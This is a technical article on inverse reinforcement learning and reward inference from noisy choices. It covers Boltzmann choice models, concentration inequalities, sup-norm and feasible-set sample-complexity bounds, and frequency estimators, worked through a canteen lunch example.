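# How many noisy choices it takes to learn a reward function: estimators, worst-case error bounds and their assumptions

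## The problem, and what a guarantee on the largest error means

Reward inference means working out what someone values from what they choose. Economists do it when they estimate preferences from purchases. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, and often do it so that a machine can pursue goals nobody has managed to write down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) includes examples such as workers picking between job offers and physicians whose treatment decisions imply a trade-off between risk and benefit. The largest application that Rawat and Rust (2026) could find, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. Because real choices are noisy and limited in number, the inferred values will be somewhat wrong. The possible size of the error depends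 on the number of choices, and in small, stable settings one can calculate it.

Suppose a person, the agent, eats at the same canteen every day and picks curry, soup or salad. The menu and the agent's tastes stay fixed. An observer tallies the choices and wants to know the reward R(a) of each dish a, a number that measures how much the agent likes it.

The observer can't just assume that the agent always picks the favourite, because the tally shows all three dishes. A common assumption is Boltzmann-rational choice, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

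P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent's choices favour higher reward. If the true rewards are 1 for curry, 0 for soup and −1 for salad, an agent with β = 1 picks curry 66.5% of the time, soup 24.5% and salad 9.0%. With β = 2 the shares become 87%, 12% and 1.6%. At β = 0 the agent picks each dish a third of the time, and as β goes to infinity the share for curry approaches 100%. Some papers use the temperature λ = 1/β instead.

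Adding 10 to every reward leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the observer can learn only the differences between rewards from the tally. The observer therefore normalises the rewards, for example by making them sum to zero, to pick one reward function among the many that produce the same choice probabilities. The formula also contains β and R only as a product, so an observer who doesn't know β can recover only βR.

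Write R̂ for the observer's estimate. The sup-norm error is the largest miss over all options:

‖R̂ − R‖∞ = max_a |R̂(a) − R(a)|

If the estimate is 0.9 for curry, 0.3 for soup and −1.2 for salad, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sup-norm error is the largest of these, 0.3. The sample complexity is the number of observed choices that suffices for a sup-norm error of at most η with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition needs both η and δ because any finite set of choices can be unrepresentative by chance. The sample complexity depends heavily on p_min, the probability of the rarest choice, which here is the 9% for salad, because the observer gets the least evidence about the dish the agent chooses least often.

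### Choices with later consequences

Many decisions affect what happens next, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which economists usually write as β. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

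The Q-function Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

In state s of an MDP, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Its choices therefore carry information about Q, and the observer has to infer R from Q. With a single state, the future is the same whatever the agent does, so the choice rule reduces to the canteen formula.

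In a tidier version, the agent maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its actions are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the best policy for this agent, called the soft-optimal policy, has exactly the Boltzmann form with β = 1/λ, provided that λ log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′,a′)/λ) replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. This "soft" maximum exceeds the ordinary one by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

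### Three inequalities

The observer sees frequencies and wants probabilities. A concentration inequality bounds the chance that the two lie far apart. Let p be the true probability of some outcome and p̂ its observed frequency in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the absolute gap:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

If you flip a fair coin 1,000 times, the chance that the share of heads misses one half by five percentage points or more is at most 2 exp(−5), about 1.3%. The true chance is nearer 0.2%, so the bound is loose. But it holds for every probability of heads p, so an observer can use it without knowing p.

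The multiplicative Chernoff bound measures the gap relative to p, for ε between 0 and 1:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ εp) ≤ 2 exp(−npε²/3)

Chernoff's bound is weaker than Hoeffding's for a fair coin but much stronger for rare outcomes. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 1% of the time, and we want the frequency of heads in 10,000 flips to be strictly between 0.5% and 1.5%. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of failure by 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Chernoff's bound gives about 0.0005. Reward inference also needs relative accuracy, because the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability, so mistaking 1% for 2% causes as large an error as mistaking 40% for 80%.

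Both inequalities concern one outcome, and the observer cares about every dish at once. The union bound covers this. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_k) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_k)

After 1,000 lunches, all three frequencies lie within five percentage points of the true probabilities with probability at least 96%. More generally, n ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) lunches suffice to estimate the probabilities of k dishes to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, that means 958 lunches for three dishes and about 1,880 for three hundred. The number of lunches grows only logarithmically with the size of the menu, but the guarantee is less useful for a large menu. With three hundred dishes, most probabilities are far below five percentage points,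 so the observer learns very little about them from estimates with that accuracy.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the choices are independent, which is false for someone who never eats curry two days running. Azuma's inequality allows each choice's probability to depend on what came before. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an agent whose tastes are still settling. The exponent in that paper's bound is −nε²/2, so the same confidence requires four times as many observations as under Hoeffding's inequality.

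### What the sup-norm buys

Suppose that every reward estimate is within η of the truth, and the observer now has to order lunch for the agent. Let b be the dish the agent likes most and c the dish with the highest estimate. Then

R(b) − R(c) ≤ [R̂(b) + η] − [R̂(c) − η]
= R̂(b) − R̂(c) + 2η ≤ 2η

where the last step holds because c has the highest estimate. The option that looks best costs the agent at most 2η compared with the real best. One can't improve on the 2. If the true rewards are η and −η and both estimates are 0, the observer may pick the worse option and lose exactly 2η.

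The same argument works for whole policies. Changing every reward by at most η changes the value of any fixed policy by at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which is η/(1 − γ). Write V for true value and V̂ for value under the estimate, with π the truly best policy and π̂ the best policy under the estimate:

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ [V̂(π) + η/(1 − γ)] − [V̂(π̂) − η/(1 − γ)]
≤ 2η/(1 − γ)

The bound assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and plans without error. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, it is 4. Each reward lies between −1 and 1, so discounted totals run from −20 to 20, and the bound is a tenth of that range. The factor 1/(1 − γ) mostly reflects that long-run values are sums of many rewards.

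The sup-norm also suits the analysis of sequential decisions. Kang proves that applying the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation to two Q-functions reduces the sup-norm distance between them to at most γ times its original value. Errors therefore shrink with each iteration, and the proof assumes nothing about which states the agent visits.

Many published guarantees bound an average error instead. For example, a reward-recovery bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) weights each squared error by how often the demonstrator visits that state and takes that action. This is a natural measure when fitting a flexible model, because data are plentiful where the weights are large. But the average can be small even when the estimated reward is badly wrong for an action the demonstrator rarely takes.

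An agent chooses lunch from a canteen's hundred dishes. It likes ninety-nine equally and avoids the other, eating it once in a thousand lunches. With β = 1, the avoided dish's reward is about 2.3 below the others. Suppose an observer overrates that dish by 2.97 and underrates each of the rest by 0.03, perhaps because the dish resembles popular ones and the observer's model generalised from them. The root-mean-square error, weighted by the agent's own choices, is only about 0.1. Yet the avoided dish now has the highest estimate, and if the observer orders it for the agent, the agent gets about 2.3 less reward than from any other dish. The sup-norm error is 2.97, which is large enough to indicate that such a mistake is possible.

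An observer who only needs to know the agent's favourite option has a much easier target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a measure for this, the best-response distance, which counts only what the agent loses when the observer's top option replaces the true best. They object that it may not be worth much in practice, because people often want an inferred reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment. In the canteen, correctly guessing that curry comes first doesn't help on the day the curry runs out. If the sup-norm error is small, the observer can still pick a nearly best dish from whatever remains.

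The stronger target can't be reached for every agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider one that takes the same action every time. Its choices fit a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others, but they fit equal rewards for every action equally well, so no amount of data can tell the two apart. The observer needs the agent to sometimes pick worse options, and to do so at a frequency that reflects how much worse they are. Boltzmann choice meets both conditions, so noise in the choices partly helps the observer.

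### Where the model came from

The choice formula predates the machine-learning problem by decades. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on the other options available. Each option's probability of being chosen is then proportional to a positive number assigned to it, and writing that number as exp(βR(a)) gives Boltzmann choice. The economist Daniel McFadden turned the idea into a statistical method in the 1970s. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Luce, Thurstone and Marschak to build what economists now call the multinomial logit model. An early use was predicting public transport ridership, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Daniel L. McFadden*.

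McFadden's models covered single decisions. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended the approach to decisions that affect later ones. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace each engine. Rust's method tries a set of reward parameters, solves the decision problem for them, calculates how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would have been, then adjusts the parameters and repeats.

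Computer scientists came to the problem separately. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning. One aim, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), was to model human and animal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms, for an agent who behaves optimally. It also characterised all the reward functions that fit such an agent. There are far too many, and they include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

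Real demonstrations are not optimal anyway. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the perfect agent with a probabilistic one. It chooses the most random distribution over behaviour that matches certain averages in the data. Rawat and Rust report that, when tested on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, it predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths. The original version treated randomness in the environment as the agent's own, which biased it towards risk-seeking. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010, and the corrected model is the soft-optimal agent described above. Kang proves that it is the same model as Rust's under matching conventions. Economists attribute the noise to passing tastes that the observer can't see, and computer scientists attribute it to a preference for randomness, but nobody could distinguish the two explanations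 from a record of states and actions.

Finite-sample guarantees came late to both fields. Economists have mostly relied on large-sample theory, which describes how estimators behave as the data grow without limit. In inverse reinforcement learning, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that all earlier work on sample complexity assumed a perfectly rational expert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since proved an explicit sup-norm bound for Boltzmann-rational agents, including agents who are still learning what they like. They leave open whether the bound is tight.

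## Choosing a model of how the agent chooses

To infer rewards from an agent's choices, an observer has to assume a rule by which the agent turns rewards into choices, and then invert that rule. Two observers who have the same data but assume different rules can infer different rewards, and more data won't remove the difference.

The oldest rule in inverse reinforcement learning is that the agent is always optimal. Write Q* for the Q-function that solves the ordinary Bellman equation. In each state, the agent takes only actions with the highest value:

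π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = max_b Q*(s,b)

A noisy agent might instead follow the canteen formula in each state separately, which is Boltzmann choice in immediate reward:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βR(s,a))

This suits choices that have no consequences. In an MDP, it describes an agent who ignores the future. Boltzmann choice in Q* brings the future back:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s,a))

Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in 2007 for Bayesian IRL, which starts from a prior probability for each reward function and updates it on the observed choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same rule when they extend their sup-norm bound to sequential problems. Finally, the soft-optimal agent is Boltzmann in a different Q-function, which solves the soft Bellman equation:

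π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ_soft(s,a))

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) (1/β) log Σ_a′ exp(βQ_soft(s′,a′))

Computer scientists call this the maximum causal entropy model. Its notation is easy to misread. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses β for a temperature, so the exponent for the Bayesian model is Q*/β.

### One lunch, four predictions

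Suppose the agent starts in a lobby, where it can eat a set lunch for a reward of 0.8 or walk to a food hall for a reward of 0. The food hall has two dishes, each with a reward of 1. Eating ends the problem, so the agent makes decisions in only two states. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

Under the ordinary Bellman equation, the food hall is worth 1, so walking is worth 0.9. Under the soft equation, the food hall is worth log(e + e) = 1.69, so walking is worth 1.52. The set lunch is worth 0.8 under both equations.

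| Rule | Value of walking, against 0.8 for the set lunch | How often the agent walks |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 0.9 | 100% |
| Boltzmann in immediate reward | 0 | 31.0% |
| Boltzmann in Q* | 0.9 | 52.5% |
| Soft-optimal | 1.52 | 67.3% |

The soft-optimal agent walks more often because the food hall has two equally good dishes instead of one. Under the ordinary equation, the second dish would add nothing to the hall's value.

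Now suppose that the agent is soft-optimal, but the observer assumes Boltzmann choice in Q* and already knows every reward except the one for the set lunch. The agent walks 67.3% of the time, so the observer computes log(0.673/0.327) = 0.72 and concludes that the set lunch has a reward of 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18. The true reward is 0.8. Observing more lunches would not remove this error of 0.62, because it comes from assuming the wrong choice rule. The error equals γ log 2/β, so for a less noisy agent with β = 10 it would be 0.06.

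Neither model is obviously right. Q* is the value of acting perfectly from the next step onwards, so an agent who is Boltzmann in Q* chooses noisily now but plans as if all its later choices will be perfect. The soft-optimal agent plans for its own randomness but counts it as a benefit. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, interprets this benefit as an option premium, the value of being able to choose an outcome instead of having it imposed. On this view, the choice between the two Bellman equations depends on whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

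### Where the exponential comes from

The shortest derivation starts from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu. Suppose also that the odds depend only on the difference in reward, through some increasing function ψ. The odds of curry over soup, multiplied by the odds of soup over salad, must equal the odds of curry over salad. So for any two differences d₁ and d₂,

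ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). In the canteen with β = 1, the odds are 2.72 for curry over soup, 2.72 for soup over salad, and 2.72² = 7.39 for curry over salad. The argument needs at least three options. With two there is nothing to chain together, and many other S-shaped curves satisfy the axiom just as well.

Luce's axiom alone doesn't settle which Bellman equation to use. For that, Pitis adds an axiom about value: the probability of choosing an option may depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. The soft model satisfies this, with

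P(a) = 1 − exp(−β × loss)

Removing one of two equally good dishes lowers the value by (log 2)/β, which gives a probability of 1/2 that the agent would have chosen that dish. Removing one of three lowers it by log(3/2)/β, which gives 1/3. Under the ordinary equation, the loss is zero in both cases although the probabilities differ, so the axiom fails. Pitis acknowledges that the axiom is strong and that the proof relies heavily on it. Anyone who doubts that two identical dishes are better than one has little reason to accept the axiom.

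The original axiom also has a well-known weakness in handling similar options. If we move half the curry into a second pot, the formula treats it as a new dish, so curry's predicted share of lunches rises from 66.5% to 80% and soup's falls from 24.5% to 15%. People probably wouldn't eat more curry just because it was in two pots. The usual fix, McFadden's nested logit model, groups similar options and uses one exponential rule to choose a group and another to choose within it.

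Economists usually derive the exponential from random utility. At each lunch, the agent's mood adds a random amount ε(a) to each dish, and the agent picks the dish with the highest total R(a) + ε(a). Suppose the moods are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)). The chance that every dish other than a has a total below x is then

exp(−e^(−βx) Σ_{b≠a} e^(βR(b)))

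Multiplying this by the probability density of dish a's own total at x and integrating over x gives exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b)), which is Boltzmann choice.

Random utility also gives the option premium a concrete meaning. If moods change daily, the better of two equally liked dishes is worth (log 2)/β more on average than a single one, which is exactly the bonus for the food hall. But the derivation depends on the noise distribution. Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, Gumbel noise is the only independent and identically distributed noise that satisfies Luce's axiom. Normally distributed moods would give a slightly different choice rule, and an observer rarely has direct evidence about how someone's moods are distributed.

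The third derivation, from maximum entropy, assumes that the observer knows only how far the agent's average reward falls short of the best available. One reason for a shortfall is that people satisfice, as Herbert Simon argued, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Among all the choice distributions with the same average reward, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. In the canteen, where the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, a shortfall of 0.425 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.149 to β = 2. Choosing at random gives a shortfall of 1 and β = 0.

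This is a good argument for what to guess when one knows nothing else, but it isn't evidence about how the agent behaves. An agent who eats curry 57.5% of the time, soup 42.5% of the time and never eats salad also has a shortfall of 0.425. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would estimate the reward gap between curry and soup as 0.3 instead of 1, and would conclude that salad is infinitely bad.

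### An agent who knows its rewards too well

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to know its rewards perfectly, even though Boltzmann choice is supposed to describe an agent with limits. In the canteen, the agent eats salad 9.0% of the time because salad's reward is −1, but if the reward were −0.88, the share would be 10%. To get the share right to within a percentage point, the agent has to know the reward of a dish it seldom eats to within about 0.1. The requirement is even stranger in an MDP, where the agent must solve the whole planning problem without error to know Q* exactly, and only then choose noisily.

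How much this matters depends on whether the agent's mistakes persist. If it makes new mistakes about each dish at every lunch, they can be treated as part of the random mood, and a lower β accounts for them. If it wrongly believes for years that the salad is awful, the observer will mistake that belief for the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deal with part of the problem by letting the agent's beliefs converge to the truth over time, but leave models of a properly bounded agent to future work.

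Economists have a model in which the agent doesn't know its rewards in advance and pays for information about them, called rational inattention. It leads to a close relative of the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βR(a))

where π₀(a) reflects how often the agent would pick option a before learning anything about today's rewards. So an exponential rule can survive imperfect knowledge, but the observer now has to separate habit from reward. If π₀ is twice as large for curry as for salad, an observer who leaves it out overstates the gap between them by log 2/β, or 0.69 at β = 1.

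### What an optimal agent leaves open

Assuming that the agent is always optimal would avoid these worries, but the observer would then learn only which option it likes best. If the agent always chooses curry over soup and salad, and each reward can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a third of all possible reward functions fit its choices. If a Boltzmann agent instead eats 665 curries, 245 soups and 90 salads, an observer who knows that β = 1 can infer that the reward for curry is about 1 higher than for soup, and the reward for soup about 1 higher than for salad.

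For an optimal agent, then, the most the observer can hope to recover is the set of all compatible rewards, known as the feasible set. It has an explicit form, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use for problems that last H steps. A reward function is compatible with the agent's behaviour if one can write it as

R_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s,a) · 1{agent never takes a}

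for some function V, with V_{H+1} = 0, and some non-negative function A. The subscript h is the step, and the last factor is 1 if the agent never takes action a in state s at step h, and 0 otherwise. V can be any assignment of long-run values to states. A is a penalty for each unused action, and it can be as large or as small as one likes within the allowed range of rewards. The formula contains no choice frequencies. It matters whether the agent ever takes an action but not how often, since an optimal agent who takes two actions must value them equally.

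An observer who wants to plan with the result still has to pick one reward function from the set. According to Lazzati and Metelli, existing methods pick any compatible reward, plan for the worst one, or average over the set using a prior. They show that the popular prior, uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They propose priors without this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward.

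### How many samples the feasible set needs

Researchers have proved sample-complexity bounds for optimal agents, but nearly every paper defines "error" differently, and none defines it as the sup-norm error of one estimated reward function.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seek only some reward function that makes the agent's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. This criterion is pass or fail, and a reward that meets it may be far from the agent's own. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the observer knows the agent's policy, so the samples serve to estimate the transitions. They also need a margin ρ (β in their notation, but unrelated to rationality). When the rewards are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, the agent's action in every state must lead to a future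 worth at least ρ more than any alternative would. Without a margin, the slightest error in the estimated transitions could reverse the comparison, and no finite sample would be enough.

For n states and k actions, their sufficient number of samples is

m ≥ (64/(αρ²)) · [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ)

where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state from the start in one step. They summarise this as n² log(nk). That understates the growth, because n probabilities that sum to 1 can't all exceed 1/n. If the first action is fixed, α therefore shrinks as states are added, and the bound grows at least as fast as n³. The constants are also enormous. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 780 billion samples.

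The same two researchers, Komanduru and Honorio (2021), later proved a lower bound of order n log n for the same goal in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They construct a large family of two-action problems that each need a different reward function but have transition probabilities too similar to distinguish with a small sample. The lower bound is far below the upper bound, which grows at least as fast as n³, so the two results don't determine how many samples are needed.

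Metelli and colleagues come closer to settling the question for the whole feasible set. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one. For each reward function in either set, find the nearest one in the other set, in the sup-norm. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy and can query a simulator for the next state after any action in any state. With S states, A actions and Hausdorff error at most ε, any algorithm then needs, on some problems, a number of queries of order

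(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants leave a wide gap between the lower bound and the guarantee for this uniform sampling. For H = 20, S = 10, A = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 88,000 queries, while uniform sampling is guaranteed to work with about 27 billion.

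A small Hausdorff distance doesn't mean that the observer has found the agent's reward, even though the distance includes a sup-norm. If the observer knows that the agent who always eats curry never varies its choice, a single lunch determines the feasible set exactly, so the Hausdorff error is zero. But two reward functions in that set can still differ by 2 on the salad, which is the whole range of the reward.

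Learning the agent's policy from observed choices costs extra. Metelli and colleagues assume that any action the agent uses has probability at least π_min, and show that the observer then needs at least

SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

observations on some problems. For the same S, H and δ, this is about 830 if π_min is 10% and about 8,700 if it is 1%. Rare actions are expensive even here. But ε doesn't appear in the expression, because the observer only has to notice that the agent uses an action, not measure how often.

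Restricting the rewards can make the problem harder. Metelli and colleagues give an example where rewards may depend only on the state and the agent's action makes one of two outcomes slightly more likely. A tiny error in the estimated transitions reverses which outcome the agent seems to prefer, and the Hausdorff distance rises to at least 1. Komanduru and Honorio also restrict rewards in this way, but their margin excludes such near-ties, and they need only one workable reward function, not the whole set.

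### Learning from recorded behaviour

Simulators that answer any query are rare. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study the more common case, where the observer has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Some states may hardly appear in the recordings, so they can't guarantee accuracy everywhere. They measure error by comparing rewards in matched pairs. Each choice of V and A in the formula for the feasible set gives one reward under the true transitions and another under the estimated ones. For each pair, they compute the gap between a chosen policy's long-run values under the two rewards, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The error is the largest average gap over all pairs.

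If the recordings are the agent's own trajectories and its policy is also used for evaluation, about H³S²/ε² trajectories suffice in the worst case, ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less when ε is small. For other recordings, the upper bound is H⁴S²C*/ε², where C* measures how poorly they cover the states that matter. The corresponding lower bound is H²SC* min(S,A)/ε², so when there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds differ only in the power of H. An observer who can explore and ask what the agent would do in the states it reaches needs about H⁴S²A/ε² trajectories, and gets a guarantee that holds for every policy instead of one.

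A low average error could still leave an observer overrating a dish the agent avoids. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by subtracting a penalty from each estimated reward, with a larger penalty where data are scarce. With high probability, no estimate then exceeds the true reward it is matched with. If the error is also at most ε for the truly best policy, planning perfectly with the estimated reward gives a policy at most ε worse than the best one. This guarantee applies to matched pairs of rewards, and the observer can't tell from it which pair contains the agent's actual reward.

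### Adding worse agents

Observing worse agents alongside an optimal one can shrink the true feasible set, which more data from the optimal agent can't do. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that observes amateurs as well as professionals. The observer watches one optimal agent and several others with the same goal, and knows an upper bound ξ on how much long-run value each of the others loses compared with the optimal agent. A reward function is compatible only if it makes the first agent optimal and keeps every other agent's loss within its bound.

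Suppose that curry, salad and soup each have a reward between 0 and 1, the optimal agent always eats curry, and a second agent always eats salad. If the observer knows that the second agent loses at most 0.2 per lunch, salad's reward must be within 0.2 of curry's. The share of reward functions that fit falls from 33% to about 10%, although soup's reward can still be anything below curry's. The second agent adds no information if it also eats curry, or if the bound on its loss is so loose that every reward function satisfies it.

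Poiani and colleagues prove that this smaller set is statistically harder to estimate than the set for a single optimal agent. They again measure error over the whole set. Uniform sampling is still the best possible strategy, up to constant and logarithmic factors, when the other agents are close enough to optimal.

The method also requires someone to supply the bounds ξ. This isn't necessary with a Boltzmann agent, because the agent sometimes takes the worse options itself, and the model can be used to calculate how much worse they are from how often it takes them.

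## Estimating rewards from repeated choices among the same options

The calculation is simplest when the agent faces the same menu every time. Suppose the menu has A options, the agent makes n independent choices from it, the rewards stay fixed, and the observer knows β. N(a) is the number of times the agent chose option a, p̂(a) = N(a)/n is the observed frequency of that choice, and p(a) is its true probability.

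Taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula gives

log p(a) = βR(a) − log Σ_b exp(βR(b))

The last term is the same for every option, so dividing by β leaves the reward plus an unknown constant. The choices can't reveal this constant, so the observer again normalises the rewards to sum to zero, which means subtracting the average:

R(a) = (1/β) [log p(a) − (1/A) Σ_b log p(b)]

The frequency estimator puts the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities:

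R̂(a) = (1/β) [log p̂(a) − (1/A) Σ_b log p̂(b)]

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the averaging strategy. They let the rewards sum to any fixed number, which doesn't affect the error as long as the true rewards have the same sum.

Economists usually set the reward of one option to zero instead. *Estimating demand for differentiated products with zeroes in market share data* (Gandhi, Lu and Shi, 2023) describes the standard method for shops, which gives buying nothing a reward of zero. A product's estimated reward is the log of its market share minus the log of the share of customers who bought nothing. For the same reason, McFadden's choice model in the statistics package Stata has only A − 1 intercepts for A options.

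In the canteen example, the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1. In 1,000 lunches, the agent picks curry 650 times, soup 255 times and salad 95 times.

| Dish | Observed frequency | True probability | Estimated reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Soup | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Salad | 0.095 | 0.090 | −0.970 | −1 | 0.030 |

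The sup-norm error is 0.047, but this figure depends on the normalisation. If the observer had set curry's reward to zero, the estimate for salad would be −1.923 when the truth is −2, and the sup-norm error would be 0.077. Error figures are comparable only if they use the same normalisation.

### Why maximum likelihood gives the same answer

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) looks for the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. Write P_R(a) for the Boltzmann probability of option a under a candidate reward function R. The logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of choices is

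L(R) = Σ_a N(a) log P_R(a)

and its derivative with respect to R(a) is

β [N(a) − nP_R(a)]

The derivative is zero for every option exactly when P_R(a) = N(a)/n. Because L is concave in the rewards, a reward function maximizes L exactly when it reproduces these observed frequencies. If the agent has chosen every option at least once, exactly one reward function whose rewards sum to zero does so, and the frequency estimator gives it.

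Mourtada (2025) explains in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* that the observed frequencies are the MLE over all probability distributions on a finite set of options. With a single menu, the Boltzmann model can express any of these distributions in terms of rewards, except those that give some option a probability of zero.

The two estimators can differ when the observer restricts the possible rewards. Suppose the observer knows that soup lies exactly halfway between curry and salad, so that the rewards are θ, 0 and −θ. A single parameter usually can't match all three frequencies exactly. For the tally above, the MLE under this restriction is 0.953, 0 and −0.953. The frequency estimator still gives soup a reward of 0.017, because it doesn't use the restriction.

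### From frequency errors to reward errors

How large can the sup-norm error be? The derivation below follows Abdel Sadek and colleagues, simplified for an agent whose tastes are fixed. It starts by subtracting the formula for the true rewards from the formula for the estimates:

R̂(a) − R(a) = (1/β) [log(p̂(a)/p(a)) − (1/A) Σ_b log(p̂(b)/p(b))]

This line requires the agent to be exactly Boltzmann-rational, with the β that the observer uses, and the two reward functions to have the same normalisation. The agent must also have chosen every option at least once, because the logarithm of zero isn't finite.

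Let m be the largest absolute value of log(p̂(a)/p(a)) over all options. The first term in the bracket is at most m in size, and so is the average, so

‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ 2m/β

This step uses only algebra and needs no new assumption. The 2 is slightly larger than necessary, because the worst case with A options is 2(1 − 1/A), which is 4/3 for three dishes.

Next, we have to turn errors in logarithms into errors in frequencies. The slope of log x is 1/x, so by the mean value theorem

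log p̂(a) − log p(a) = (p̂(a) − p(a))/ξ

for some ξ between p̂(a) and p(a). The right-hand side is largest when ξ is smallest. Let κ be the smallest number among all the observed frequencies and all the true probabilities. Then every ξ is at least κ, and

‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ (2/(βκ)) max_a |p̂(a) − p(a)|

Again, the inequality requires only that no frequency is zero. The argument so far makes no probabilistic assumptions, so the inequality would hold even if the agent's choices depended on each other.

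The last step bounds the frequency errors. If the choices are independent and have the same probabilities every time, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound together limit the chance that any of the A frequencies misses by ε or more to 2A exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n))

So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ (2/(βκ)) √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n))

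For the canteen, with A = 3, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.049. The smallest of the three observed frequencies and three true probabilities is salad's true probability, so κ = 0.090 and the bound is 2 × 0.049/0.090, or about 1.1.

### What the observer can calculate

The value of κ depends on the true probabilities, which the observer doesn't know. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound on the error in the logarithm of a single action's frequency. They assume that the observer knows a number α below the action's true probability. If the frequency is within ε of the true probability, both are at least α − ε, which can take the place of κ.

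The observer can sometimes find α from limits on the rewards. If the observer knows that the three rewards sum to zero and lie between −1 and 1, the smallest probability any dish can have at β = 1 is 0.090, which is also salad's probability. Every observed frequency in the tally is above this, so the observer is justified in using κ = 0.090 and arriving at 1.1.

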